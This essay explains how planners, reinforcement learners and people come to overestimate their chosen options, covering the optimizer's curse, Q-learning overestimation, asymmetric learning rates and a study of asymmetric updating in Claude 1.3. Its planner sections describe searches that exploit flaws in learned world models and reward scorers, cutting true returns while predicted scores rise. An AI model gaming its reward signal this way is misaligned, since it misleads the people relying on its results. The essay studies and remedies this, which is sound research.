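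More data doesn't solve the problem. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a task in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and two gambles lose on average, though one of them sometimes gives 1. Even with unlimited data, a model asked for a return of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17. They also prove that such a model can reliably reach a goal only if assuming the goal has been reached doesn't change the odds of chance events.

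Their solution, ESPER, sorts the recorded attempts into groups that are independent of luck, then replaces each attempt's return with its group's average. In the earlier example, every gamble would be labeled 1 and every safe choice 2, so asking for the highest return would lead to the safe choice. ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task, where a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. On the puzzle game 2048, which adds random tiles, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer 0.57.

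*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows, however, that exact imitation of successful attempts never does worse than the recorded behavior if the definition of success matches the real objective. For example, a payoff of 4 could count as a success every time and a payoff of 2 half the time. If the recorded choices are split evenly between the safe option and the gamble, the imitator then takes the safe option two thirds of the time, and its average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.67. If only payoffs above 2 count as successes, it always gambles and its average falls to 1. Russo finds that a moderately high threshold for success can help, because it separates good options from mediocre ones more sharply, but a very high threshold favors options with volatile results.

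Russo adds that this kind of luck can't occur in generating text, since each word the model chooses is simply added to the text. But that doesn't protect a model that also has to deal with unpredictable users or tools.

### Planners that generate whole futures

Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it step by step. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses one to generate plans. The planner, Diffuser, produces a whole sequence of situations and actions at once, guided by reward through the same exponential formula that Levine uses. Diffuser treats actions as "simply additional dimensions of the state", so the guidance can improve a plan by changing what the agent does or what happens to it. In the paper's planning problem, each action fully determines what happens next.

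In *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search*, Banerjee and Schneider (2026) applied this method to a simulated robot looking for a hidden object. In the simplest case, the object is in one of 16 cells in a row, and the robot has a noisy sensor that covers at most three cells at a time. In the plans Diffuser generated, the robot found the object on its first look. The later looks did little to cover the rest of the row, though six well-placed looks would have covered all of it.

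Banerjee and Schneider corrected this by generating only the actions. Their planner takes the robot's current beliefs as given and scores each sequence of looks by its average result over the places where the object might be. It found the object in fewer looks than the other methods they tested. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) instead predicts the range of returns a plan might produce and lets the user choose how much risk to accept.

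A planner can also get this error from its world model. Engineers who train a robot's world model mainly on successful demonstrations in effect assume success before any planning starts. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that was told the robot would fail to lift a milk carton but generated a video of the robot lifting it.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to repair such models by altering the actions in successful demonstrations, running the altered versions, and training on the results. Before this training, a model rated 80% of 484 failing action sequences as likely successes. Afterward, four separately trained models rated between 30% and 43% of them as likely successes. Training on the same number of failures from a robot's ordinary attempts helped much less, perhaps because those failures didn't show what a different action would have done from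 the same starting point.

However, a model can become less optimistic without becoming more accurate. In one repaired model, the share of successful sequences wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the models rated fewer than 3% of failures as successes, but only because they rated almost everything as a failure. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a repair that improved accuracy, cutting the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

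### Whether the brain mislabels what it controls

A commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that human motivated reasoning is this same error, though they call the idea "kinda vibesy". On this view, the brain plans by something like inference but doesn't carefully track which probabilities it can change. The late-night Civilization player should revise only the probability of staying up, but also revises the probability of being tired after staying up. The commenter thinks this might happen when the brain predicts that the player will keep playing but also demands that they not be tired tomorrow, and it can reconcile the two only if staying up doesn't make them tired.

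The formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose staying up to play is worth 1, being tired is worth −3, going to bed is worth 0, and the true chance of being tired after staying up is 80%. A planner that keeps that chance fixed at 80% stays up 20% of the time. One that assumes success stays up 39% of the time and estimates only a 17% chance of being tired if it does.

Another commenter calls diffusion planning "entirely made from motivated reasoning", arguing that a single large network that handles everything can't easily separate predicting an outcome, choosing an action to bring it about, and inferring the situation from the desired outcome. "Entirely" is too strong, because a diffusion planner has no probabilities to distort when each action has one known result. But the description fits the robot that planned to find its object on the first look well.

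Another commenter objects to the post's theory by pointing out that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets even when this brings no obvious short-term benefit. The hypothesis can also explain this case. A planner that assumes success would overrate the tickets too, because a large prize gives winning a large weight.

The hypothesis is best at explaining wishful thinking. It explains why the player overestimates the chance of feeling fine tomorrow, but not the argument that the middle of a turn is a bad place to stop. Explaining that argument would take a further step, such as searching for facts that would justify the altered probability.

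Neither commenter offers experimental evidence, but the formula makes testable predictions. It multiplies the odds of an outcome by the exponential of its reward. If a prize doubles the odds people give to winning, a prize worth twice as much to them should quadruple the original odds, whatever those were. Rewards should not change the odds of outcomes that people consider certain or impossible. Experimenters would have to elicit these odds through side bets.

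Another useful test would compare people choosing an action with people who want the same outcome and have the same information but have nothing to decide. Greater optimism among those choosing would support the hypothesis. Equal optimism about things nobody can influence, such as the weather at a friend's wedding, would suggest another cause, unless the brain treats even the weather as something it controls. People who exaggerate dangers are also hard to explain this way, because assuming success should make bad outcomes seem less likely.

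The brain does label some of its own actions. Ortega and colleagues note that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. The hypothesis would gain direct support if researchers found a similar signal for actions people are only considering, and found more wishful thinking in people whose signal is weaker.

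### Which agents the error affects

A planner that calculates the average result of each action using fixed odds doesn't make this error, so neither acting nor having limited computing power makes the error inevitable. Planners that infer their actions and the resulting events together make it by default, and holding the odds fixed corrects it.

That correction requires knowing what the agent controls. In a board game, a programmer can specify which moves the player controls. A robot may have to try actions that fail to learn this, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Recordings of people's behavior may not be enough, however many there are, because they can leave out what those people knew when they acted. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning to act from such recordings alone as an open problem.

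A bounded agent can plan too optimistically even when nothing in its world happens by chance. In Banerjee and Schneider's search, the object never moved, but the planner still assumed a lucky find because the robot didn't know where the object was.

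## Overestimates that come from picking the best-looking option

Choosing among options can by itself bias a bounded agent's errors toward what it wants. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will often pick one it has overestimated, even if it has no hopes about any of the options and its estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, named this effect and showed that it doesn't require biased estimates. Suppose a company is choosing among ten projects. Its analysts estimate the value of each one, and each estimate is right on average. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. Then

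average of the highest estimate ≥ highest true value ≥ average true value of the chosen project.

The first inequality holds because the estimate for the truly best project is right on average, and the highest estimate is never below it. The second holds because no project is worth more than the best one. The company should therefore expect to be disappointed unless its errors never affect which project has the highest estimate.

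If all ten projects are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.54 too high on average. With three projects the excess is 0.85, and with thirty it is about 2, because a larger set is more likely to contain an estimate that is far too high.

The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option can then be chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate. With three options whose true values are one unit apart, the chosen option is overestimated by an average of 0.54. When they are three units apart, the average is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced the values 0.22 and 0.00 that a faulty simulation had produced.

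Companies that test changes to their websites have the same problem. They launch the changes that did best in trials, and the measured effects of those changes are often too high, as Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*.

### Adjusting the estimates before choosing

If the true values of the ten projects also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of zero, the highest estimate averages about 2.2, but the chosen project's true value averages only about 1.1. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of any high estimate is error. Halving every estimate before choosing removes the expected disappointment, because the highest estimate then averages about 1.1, the same as the chosen project's true value.

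Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, which uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the agent knew about such options beforehand. If the true values have standard deviation s and the errors have standard deviation e, the corrected estimate is

estimate × s² / (s² + e²).

The original estimates were unbiased in the sense that repeated estimates of the same project would average out to its true value. But the company needs projects with an estimate of 2 to be worth 2 on average, and in this example they are worth 1. An agent whose estimates are calibrated in this way does not suffer from the optimizer's curse.

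The correction can change the ranking, and therefore the choice, only when some estimates are rougher than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post about Smith and Winkler's paper, imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. One box is labeled 50, and its label is exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by as much as 19, and the highest of them is 60. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the right choice.

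### Learning agents that overrate their own future

An agent that learns from rewards can make this mistake thousands of times and build each new estimate on the last. Q-learning, a widely used method, stores a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After taking an action, receiving reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, the agent moves the stored number toward

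r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that taking the maximum of several estimates produces overestimates even when the errors average zero. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, that is 0.067. The agent then uses the inflated number to estimate the value of the previous situation, where it takes another maximum. If this happened in every situation and the discount factor γ were 0.95, the estimates would settle about 1.3 too high. In one of Thrun and Schwartz's robot simulations, the learned values were often too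 high by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

In *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010), a Q-learning agent playing roulette chose between walking away, which is worth nothing, and 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average. After trying every bet 100,000 times, the agent valued each of them at more than $22. A different learning schedule reduced this to just under $10. Each bet brings the player back to the same table, so its estimated value includes the value of whichever bet looks best next. Overestimating the best-looking bet therefore raises the estimates of every bet, including that one.

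More experience reduces the error, but slowly. For a simple one-choice problem, *ADDQ* (2025) derives a minimum overestimate that grows with the noise and the number of actions. This minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many attempts.

Overestimates can also arise without any randomness in the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) studies DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. The games were deterministic, but DQN overestimated its future score in all 49 of them. A network of limited size trained on limited data makes errors even when nothing is random. If several actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values average to zero without all being zero, at least one error must be positive, so the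 highest estimate must be too high.

The overestimates also hurt performance. In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. But in Pong it played perfectly even though its estimates were slightly too high. An error that raises the estimate for every option equally doesn't change which one the agent picks.

### What reducing the overestimates costs

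Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates learned from separate experiences. The algorithm picks an action with one set and estimates its value with the other. An error that makes an action look too good in the first set doesn't inflate the value estimate, because the second set's errors are independent of it.

However, this method can produce estimates that are too low. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and noise in the first set makes the agent pick the worse one 24% of the time. The second set's estimate of the chosen action then averages 0.76. This accurately predicts the average value of the agent's choice, but it undervalues a situation in which the agent could learn to get 1. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly shows that, in experiments, the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know.

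The 2015 paper adapted the idea to neural networks by using an older copy of the same network as the second set of estimates. The resulting system, Double DQN, raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's. But an older copy shares many of the newer one's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of estimates that shared most of one network, which reduced the overestimates in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Fully separate networks reduced the overestimates further, often so far that they became underestimates, but scored lower overall than the shared network. Splitting the training data as well lowered the estimates again and made play substantially worse.

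Other designs accept underestimates as the safer error. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced a method that trains two estimators and uses the lower of their two values. This prevents overestimates from building up, but *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it leads to underestimates instead. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse, since the lower of two independent estimates with errors of standard deviation 1 is 0.56 too low on average.

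An agent can also average its estimates over the actions it would actually take, instead of using the maximum. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested this by adding noise with an average of zero to an agent's estimates. The estimates settled too high when the agent used the maximum but barely moved when it used the average. However, the agent that used the maximum learned faster.

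### Planners that find the flaws in their models

A planner that searches a learned world model may consider thousands of action sequences. It can choose one because the sequence is good or because the model overestimates how good it is. Engineers call the second case model exploitation.

In the simple bell-curve example, more search should still help. With a thousand projects instead of ten, the winner's uncorrected estimate would rise to about 4.6 and the project would deliver about 2.3, so the company would be more disappointed but also better off. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that more search can make real planners' results worse. In one task, a planner had to steer an agent through a door to a goal. In each round it sampled 300 plans, kept the 30 that its model rated best, and sampled similar plans in the next round. The share of its plans that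 worked in the simulator fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the model's ratings kept rising.

Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and seven of them lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved. The model's own ratings were almost useless for telling the failures from the successes, because the search had selected both for looking successful. The remedy was a second small network that inferred which actions must have led to the predicted situations. Penalizing plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones raised the success rate on the door task from 39% to 76%. This check added at most about 3% to the planning time in the tests.

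The same thing happens when the agent has a perfect model of the world but must learn what counts as good. Bakshi and Bose (2026, *Goodhart in the Planner*) trained scorers on people's judgments of which of two robot clips was better. A robot that copied demonstrations opened a drawer in 10 of 10 attempts. With a planner searching hard for high-scoring actions, it opened the drawer in 0 of 20, and across their tasks hard search cut the true return by up to 76%. The scorers matched 75% to 97% of the judgments held back for testing. That test measures accuracy on typical behavior, but the planner's search leads to unusual behavior, where the scorers are most wrong.

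*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some version of this problem is nearly unavoidable. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. Once the set of possible policies is large enough, essentially every model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking is exploitable. But the theorem only shows that a misranked pair exists. The planner may never consider that pair, and a model can misrank two policies while underestimating both.

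The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to keep such mistakes small. Some systems do avoid large ones. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that short plans and replanning at every step help. Search is also not the only source of a planner's optimism. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return by about 2, with little difference between search methods. The paper attributes this to a value estimate deliberately trained toward the upper range of outcomes.

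### Optimism and pessimism as rules for choosing

Some agents act optimistically on purpose. A method called upper confidence bounds adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries that option more. For example, an agent might have played slot machine A 100 times for an average of 50 cents and machine B four times for an average of 40 cents. If the bonus is one dollar divided by the square root of the number of plays, A scores 60 cents and B scores 90, so the agent tries B. If B is worse, further plays will reveal this as the bonus shrinks.

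An agent can apply the same rule to whole theories of the world. The optimistic agents that Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter studied keep a set of possible worlds and act as if the most favorable one that fits their observations were real. If a new observation contradicts that world, they discard it and switch to the most favorable one left.

This optimism differs from the optimizer's curse in where it appears. Van Hasselt points out that valuing every roulette bet at zero would already be optimistic, since no bet is worth more than that. Exploration would soon correct that optimism, but Q-learning's estimates were still $22 after 100,000 tries, when the agent had no uncertainty left to justify them.

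A pessimistic agent subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. This gives machine A 40 cents and machine B minus 10 cents, so the agent stays with A. Pessimism makes sense in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out before it has to perform. If it overrates an action that rarely appears in the records, it won't find out in time to correct the mistake. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) finds that subtracting an amount proportional to uncertainty is enough to control overestimation in an agent that learns from stored experience while it continues to act.

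Bakshi and Bose's safest planner uses a similar rule. It starts from the copied behavior and moves toward what the scorer likes only as far as this increases

predicted gain − e × distance moved,

where e is the spread of the scorer's errors across the plans under consideration. They prove that if e is at least as large as the spread of the scorer's ratings, no change can guarantee an improvement, so the planner should keep to the copied behavior. On the drawer task and one other, this rule preserved 86% to 94% of the copied behavior's return. It was also too cautious on tasks where search would have helped.

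In 2020, Michael Cohen and Hutter described a general agent that takes pessimism further by considering a set of plausible worlds and choosing the policy that does best in the worst of them. Because such an agent would rarely explore, it can hand control to a human mentor when its own prospects look poor. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before, and will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

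None of these rules requires a false belief. The optimist and the pessimist at the slot machines can both report averages of 50 and 40 cents, and they would accept the same side bets about the next payout. An agent needs to store only one extra number per option to keep this forecast alongside the score that includes the bonus.

### What a bounded agent can correct

The Bayesian correction is only as good as its prior, and several commenters on the LessWrong post ask where the prior should come from. A poor prior can make an agent too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose the company with ten projects halves its estimates because it thinks the projects' true values have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the winner's corrected estimate is 0.86 but the project delivers 0.34. If it is 2, the corrected estimate is 1.7 and the project delivers 2.8.

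The optimistic bias returns when the prior is wrong by different amounts for different options. A company that overrates software projects and underrates construction projects will mostly choose software and be disappointed, even if its errors cancel out across all the projects it considers.

An agent without a prior could try to subtract the expected excess, but this requires knowing how large the errors are and how many options it searched. For equally good options with errors of standard deviation 1, the excess is 1.54 if there were ten options and 3.24 if there were a thousand. An executive who sees only the recommended project may have no idea how many others the analysts rejected. (With a correct prior the number doesn't matter, because half of a high estimate is still error however many projects the company considered.)

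Measuring the winner again avoids both requirements. If the second measurement has independent errors, it is right on average about the chosen project, regardless of the prior or the number of rivals. This takes time and data, and the company has to accept the second figure. If the company drops projects that do badly in the second round and keeps the others, the estimates for the remaining projects will again be too high. The errors must also be independent. Double DQN only partly reduced overestimation because it evaluated its choices with an older copy of the same network, whose errors were not fully independent.

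A less demanding approach is to keep a record of forecasts and results. If an agent's chosen projects usually deliver half of what it expected, it can halve its next forecast without knowing why the earlier ones were too high. This works for repeated decisions with prompt results, provided the agent learns at least as much from disappointments as from pleasant surprises. It helps little with a decision made once, such as whether to build a new kind of power station.

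A bounded agent therefore need not be optimistic on average, since a large enough margin of caution can always cancel the optimism. But it cannot guarantee that it has chosen the right margin, and if it takes its estimates at face value, it will on average overestimate the option it chooses.

### How much of the planning fallacy this explains

In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The optimizer's curse offers an explanation without wishful thinking. Suppose a job will cost $100,000 whoever does it, and ten builders make honest estimates with errors of standard deviation $10,000. If the lowest estimate wins, it will be about $15,400 too low on average, and the client will see a large overrun even though the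 builders as a group were unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites an early discussion of a similar effect in economics, a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects.

This explanation works less well for tasks that nobody selected. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted about 34 days on average and took about 56. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as possible, they predicted only about 49. Students have to write a thesis whatever the forecast, so they didn't pick it over other projects because its forecast looked good. They may have chosen the fastest-looking of several plans for writing it, which would make their forecasts somewhat too optimistic, but probably not by 22 days.

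Another mechanism that doesn't require wishful thinking could explain part of the remaining optimism. Suppose a task has five steps, each of which independently takes one day with probability 80% and four days with probability 20%. Someone who assumes each step will take its most likely time predicts five days. The average is eight days, and the chance of finishing in five is about 33%. The planner has imagined a single course of events instead of averaging over many, which is a natural shortcut for someone with little computing power.

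The remedy for both errors is to give weight to how long similar projects have taken, which amounts to using a prior. People often have this information but neglect it. The choice among options and the limits of imagination don't fully explain this neglect, and wishful thinking may also contribute.

Researchers can use bidding records to measure how much selection contributes. If selection explains the whole error, the average of all the bids, including the losing ones, should match what such jobs cost. If the average bid is too low, the builders were too optimistic before anyone chose among them, or they bid low on purpose to get the work.

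## Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

An agent can use its record of past forecasts to correct excessive optimism only if it learns as much from disappointments as from pleasant surprises. Many studies suggest that people learn more from pleasant surprises. This asymmetry pushes an estimate too high and keeps it there however much experience the agent has, whereas the errors behind the optimizer's curse shrink as data accumulate.

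### How unequal learning inflates an estimate

The usual model is a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. An agent keeps an estimate V of what an option pays. After each result r, it moves V part of the way toward r, and the learning rate is the fraction of the distance it moves. The asymmetric version has two learning rates, α⁺ for results better than expected and α⁻ for results worse than expected:

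V becomes V + α⁺(r − V) if r is above V, and

V becomes V + α⁻(r − V) if r is below V.

Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. A win raises the estimate by α⁺(1 − V), and a loss lowers it by α⁻V. The estimate stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

p · α⁺ · (1 − V) = (1 − p) · α⁻ · V.

Solving for V gives the level at which the estimate settles:

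V = pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻).

With equal learning rates, V settles at p, the true success rate. If α⁺ is 0.3 and α⁻ is 0.1, the learner comes to estimate that a machine that pays 10% of the time pays 25% of the time. The table compares this learner with a pessimistic one that has the two rates swapped.

| True success rate | Optimistic learner's estimate | Pessimistic learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
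| 10% | 25% | 4% |
| 20% | 43% | 8% |
| 80% | 92% | 57% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% |

The optimistic learner's beliefs also violate conservation of expected evidence. Once its estimate has settled at 25%, that estimate implies that the next play will raise it by almost four percentage points on average. The actual average change is zero, because the machine pays out less often than the learner thinks.

Equivalently, the learner multiplies the true odds of winning by α⁺/α⁻, which is three in this example, whatever the size of the prize. A planner that assumes it has reached its goal also inflates the odds, but by a factor that grows with the prize. Experimenters could therefore tell the two errors apart by varying the prize and asking people to estimate their odds of winning.

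### When inflated estimates lead to better choices

The optimistic learner's estimates are wrong for all four machines, but they can still help it choose. The two poor machines have true success rates of 10% and 20%, and the learner's estimates for them are 18 points apart. The wider gap helps an agent that sometimes picks the wrong option by accident. Under a standard formula for noisy choice with moderate noise (a "temperature" of 0.1), an agent with accurate estimates picks the 20% machine over the 10% machine 73% of the time, while the optimistic learner does so 86% of the time.

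For the two rich machines, the optimistic learner's estimates differ by only 4 points, because they can't go above 100%, and it picks the better machine 60% of the time. The pessimistic learner's estimates differ by 18 points, and it picks the better machine 86% of the time. With learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1, optimism widens the estimated gap between similar options if they succeed less than about 37% of the time. That threshold approaches 50% as the two learning rates get closer.

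Cazé and van der Meer reported this pattern in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes* (2010), using simulations with the same four success rates, and developed the analysis in a 2013 paper of the same name. The learner that favored gains did best with the poor options, and the one that favored losses did best with the rich ones. They also point out that when an unbiased learner's estimates are close together, random wins and losses keep changing which is higher.

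An agent that also sees what the rejected option would have paid can avoid this dependence on how rich the options are. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, simulated a learner with a higher learning rate for results that confirm its choice than for results that contradict it. Wins for the chosen option and losses for the rejected one confirm the choice. The learner therefore overrates the option it picks and underrates the one it rejects. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, a learner that nearly always picks the 90% machine over the 80% machine rates them at 96% and 57%. If it nearly always picks the 20% machine over the 10% machine, it rates them at 43% and 4%. The gap grows from 10 points to 39 in both cases.

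In their simulations of stable tasks, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz compared this biased learner with one that averages all the rewards it has seen. The averaging learner earned about 0.2% more when there was no noise in the choices, but the biased learner earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more at three increasing levels of noise. The comparison somewhat favors the biased learner because it used the best learning rates for each level of noise, which a real agent wouldn't know in advance.

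The biased learner can also get stuck on the wrong option. Suppose early luck leads it to prefer the 80% machine to the 90% one. It then comes to rate the 80% machine at 92% and the 90% machine at 75%, even though it sees the results of both on every round. For a learner that always picks the option it rates higher, the danger begins when the ratio of the two learning rates exceeds

√(odds of the better option / odds of the worse option).

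For these machines the odds are 9 and 4, so the critical ratio is 1.5. For machines that pay 75% and 25% of the time, the ratio is 3, because the evidence against a wrong preference is much stronger. Lucky and unlucky streaks can eventually free a stuck learner, which took about 500 rounds in one simulation.

### The dispute over beliefs about one's own future

Much of the interest in asymmetric learning in people comes from experiments that the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues published in 2011. Participants estimated their chances of misfortunes such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, learned the average rate for people like them, and then estimated again. An average below their first estimate changed their answers more than an average above it did.

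In 2016, Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues argued that this pattern is a statistical artifact. They showed that simulated unbiased reasoners also produce it, and they found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own. One problem is that experimenters can mistake good news for bad. Suppose someone thinks the average risk of being robbed is 20% and that their own risk is half that, because they rarely go out at night. They then learn that the average is only 15%. This is good news, and they should lower their own estimate from 10% to 7.5%. But an experimenter who compares the 15% with the person's original estimate of 10% will record it as bad news and conclude that the person responded by becoming more hopeful.

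The reverse mistake can happen with people at high risk. But the errors needn't cancel out, because a few people at high risk can raise the average for a rare misfortune and leave most people below it. The original task also included only unpleasant events, so someone who finds it easier to lower a probability than to raise one would look optimistic on it, whatever they wanted to be true.

Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias had survived three tests designed to meet these criticisms. Another way to answer them is to replace life events with a task where the experimenter sets the probabilities and some outcomes are pleasant. Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) used such a task in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* and found a similar asymmetry. Their result makes asymmetric learning more plausible in general, but it can't show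 that the studies of life events measured it correctly.

### What people do in simple gambling tasks

The participants in the 2017 study repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, each of which paid €0.50 either 25% or 75% of the time. They saw each of four pairs 24 times and had to learn from the results which symbols paid more often. The researchers then estimated the learning rates that best fit each person's choices. Among 50 people, the average rates were 0.36 for better-than-expected results and 0.22 for worse-than-expected ones. In a second experiment, 35 people lost €0.50 whenever they didn't win, and the rates were 0.45 and 0.18. Someone who kept learning at these average rates would come to treat a 25% chance of winning as about 35% in the first experiment and 45% in the second.

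The averages hide large differences between people. A model with a single learning rate described half of the first group better than a model with two. The other half had average rates of 0.27 for good outcomes and 0.04 for bad ones, so they barely reacted to losses. Both halves were about equally good at finding the better symbol. When both symbols paid 25% of the time, the people who barely reacted to losses chose their favorite 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. Unlike an exploration bonus, this kind of optimism made people stay with an option they had already tried.

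In 2020, Valérian Chambon and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry depends on people making the choice themselves. Their abstract, which a LessWrong user reposted as *linkpost choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, describes four experiments that mixed free and forced choices. People learned more from good results than from bad ones only when they had chosen freely. This held whether they chose by pressing a button or by not pressing it. In related experiments that also revealed the result of the rejected option, people learned more from its losses than from its wins. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz cite a similar finding that heart surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but didn't learn this way from colleagues' successes.

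These findings suggest that people are biased toward thinking they chose well, rather than toward good news in general, which is how Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) interpret their results in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*. This bias is closer to motivated reasoning than a general bias toward good news would be, because it favors one particular conclusion.

People don't seem to adjust the bias to how rewarding their options are. Chambon and colleagues found it at both low and high reward rates, although in theory a pessimistic bias works better at high rates when people see only the results of what they chose. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz find this puzzling, and think that either people fail to maximize their rewards here or the theory is incomplete, perhaps because it leaves out how confident people are in each choice.

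People can also adjust their learning rates to learn more from whichever kind of outcome is more informative. Participants did this in *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments*, where experimenters separately varied how quickly the patterns of wins and losses changed. In the simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, a low learning rate for losses tends to earn more in a stable environment, but a higher rate earns more in a changing environment, since a run of losses is often the first sign that a good option has turned bad.

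### Whether habits or caution could explain the results

Researchers inferred all these learning rates from people's choices, not from what people said they believed. A habit of repeating one's last choice could therefore look like asymmetric learning, as Kentaro Katahira showed in 2018. Someone who usually presses the same symbol again, whatever happens, will often stay with it after a loss. A model without a term for habit can fit this behavior only by treating the loss as having hardly lowered the person's estimate of the symbol's value.

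A habit of repeating one's own choices could also explain the results of the experiments with forced choices. People have no choice of their own to repeat after a computer has chosen for them, so the habit could produce an asymmetry that appears only after free choices. The habit could explain the results for rejected options too, because a person who keeps choosing the same symbol will seem to ignore the other one's wins.

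Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, found that even a perfectly rational learner can look biased. A learner that starts with no idea how often a machine pays and then applies Bayes' rule moves its estimate

1 / (t + 3)

of the way toward the next result after seeing t results. It moves a third of the way after the first result and a thirteenth of the way after the eleventh, and it treats wins and losses alike. As its estimates become more stable, it switches between machines less often. When Godara fitted the usual model to choices made by such a learner, the model's learning rates showed the same kinds of bias that researchers have found in people. The usual model assumes that the rates stay constant, so it can reproduce the decline in switching only by making them unequal.

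Brain scans in the 2017 study by Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, however, offer some evidence that the asymmetry involves how people process results and not just which symbol they pick. People with a larger asymmetry had stronger responses to unexpected rewards in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions involved in processing reward. The strength of these responses was unrelated to how randomly people chose. But every win in the task was also better than expected, so the scans couldn't show whether the brain was responding to the win itself or to the surprise.

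A more direct test would be to have people bet, after the last round, on how often each symbol pays. If a symbol pays 25% of the time, someone with accurate beliefs and a strong habit should estimate about 25%, while an asymmetric learner should estimate well above that. Having people also bet on symbols that others had chosen would show whether the bias depends on having made the choice.

### Language models and agents trained only on reward

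An agent that learned nothing from people should lack asymmetric learning if the asymmetry is an accident of human evolution. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues looked for it in two kinds of artificial agent in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024). One was Claude 1.3, an early language model from Anthropic. The researchers described visits to casinos with two slot machines each, listed the results so far, and asked the model which machine to play next. Its training was complete, so it could learn only from that list.

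The learning rates fitted to Claude 1.3's choices were 0.87 after good results and 0.10 after bad ones, a much larger asymmetry than in people. With these rates, one win would raise an estimate of 50% to about 94%, and it would take six losses in a row to bring it back down to 50%. When the model was also shown what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid, it learned more from bad results than from good ones for that machine. In a task where the prompt attributed some results to another player, the asymmetry disappeared for those results, while the rates for the model's own choices were 0.35 after good results and 0.08 after bad ones.

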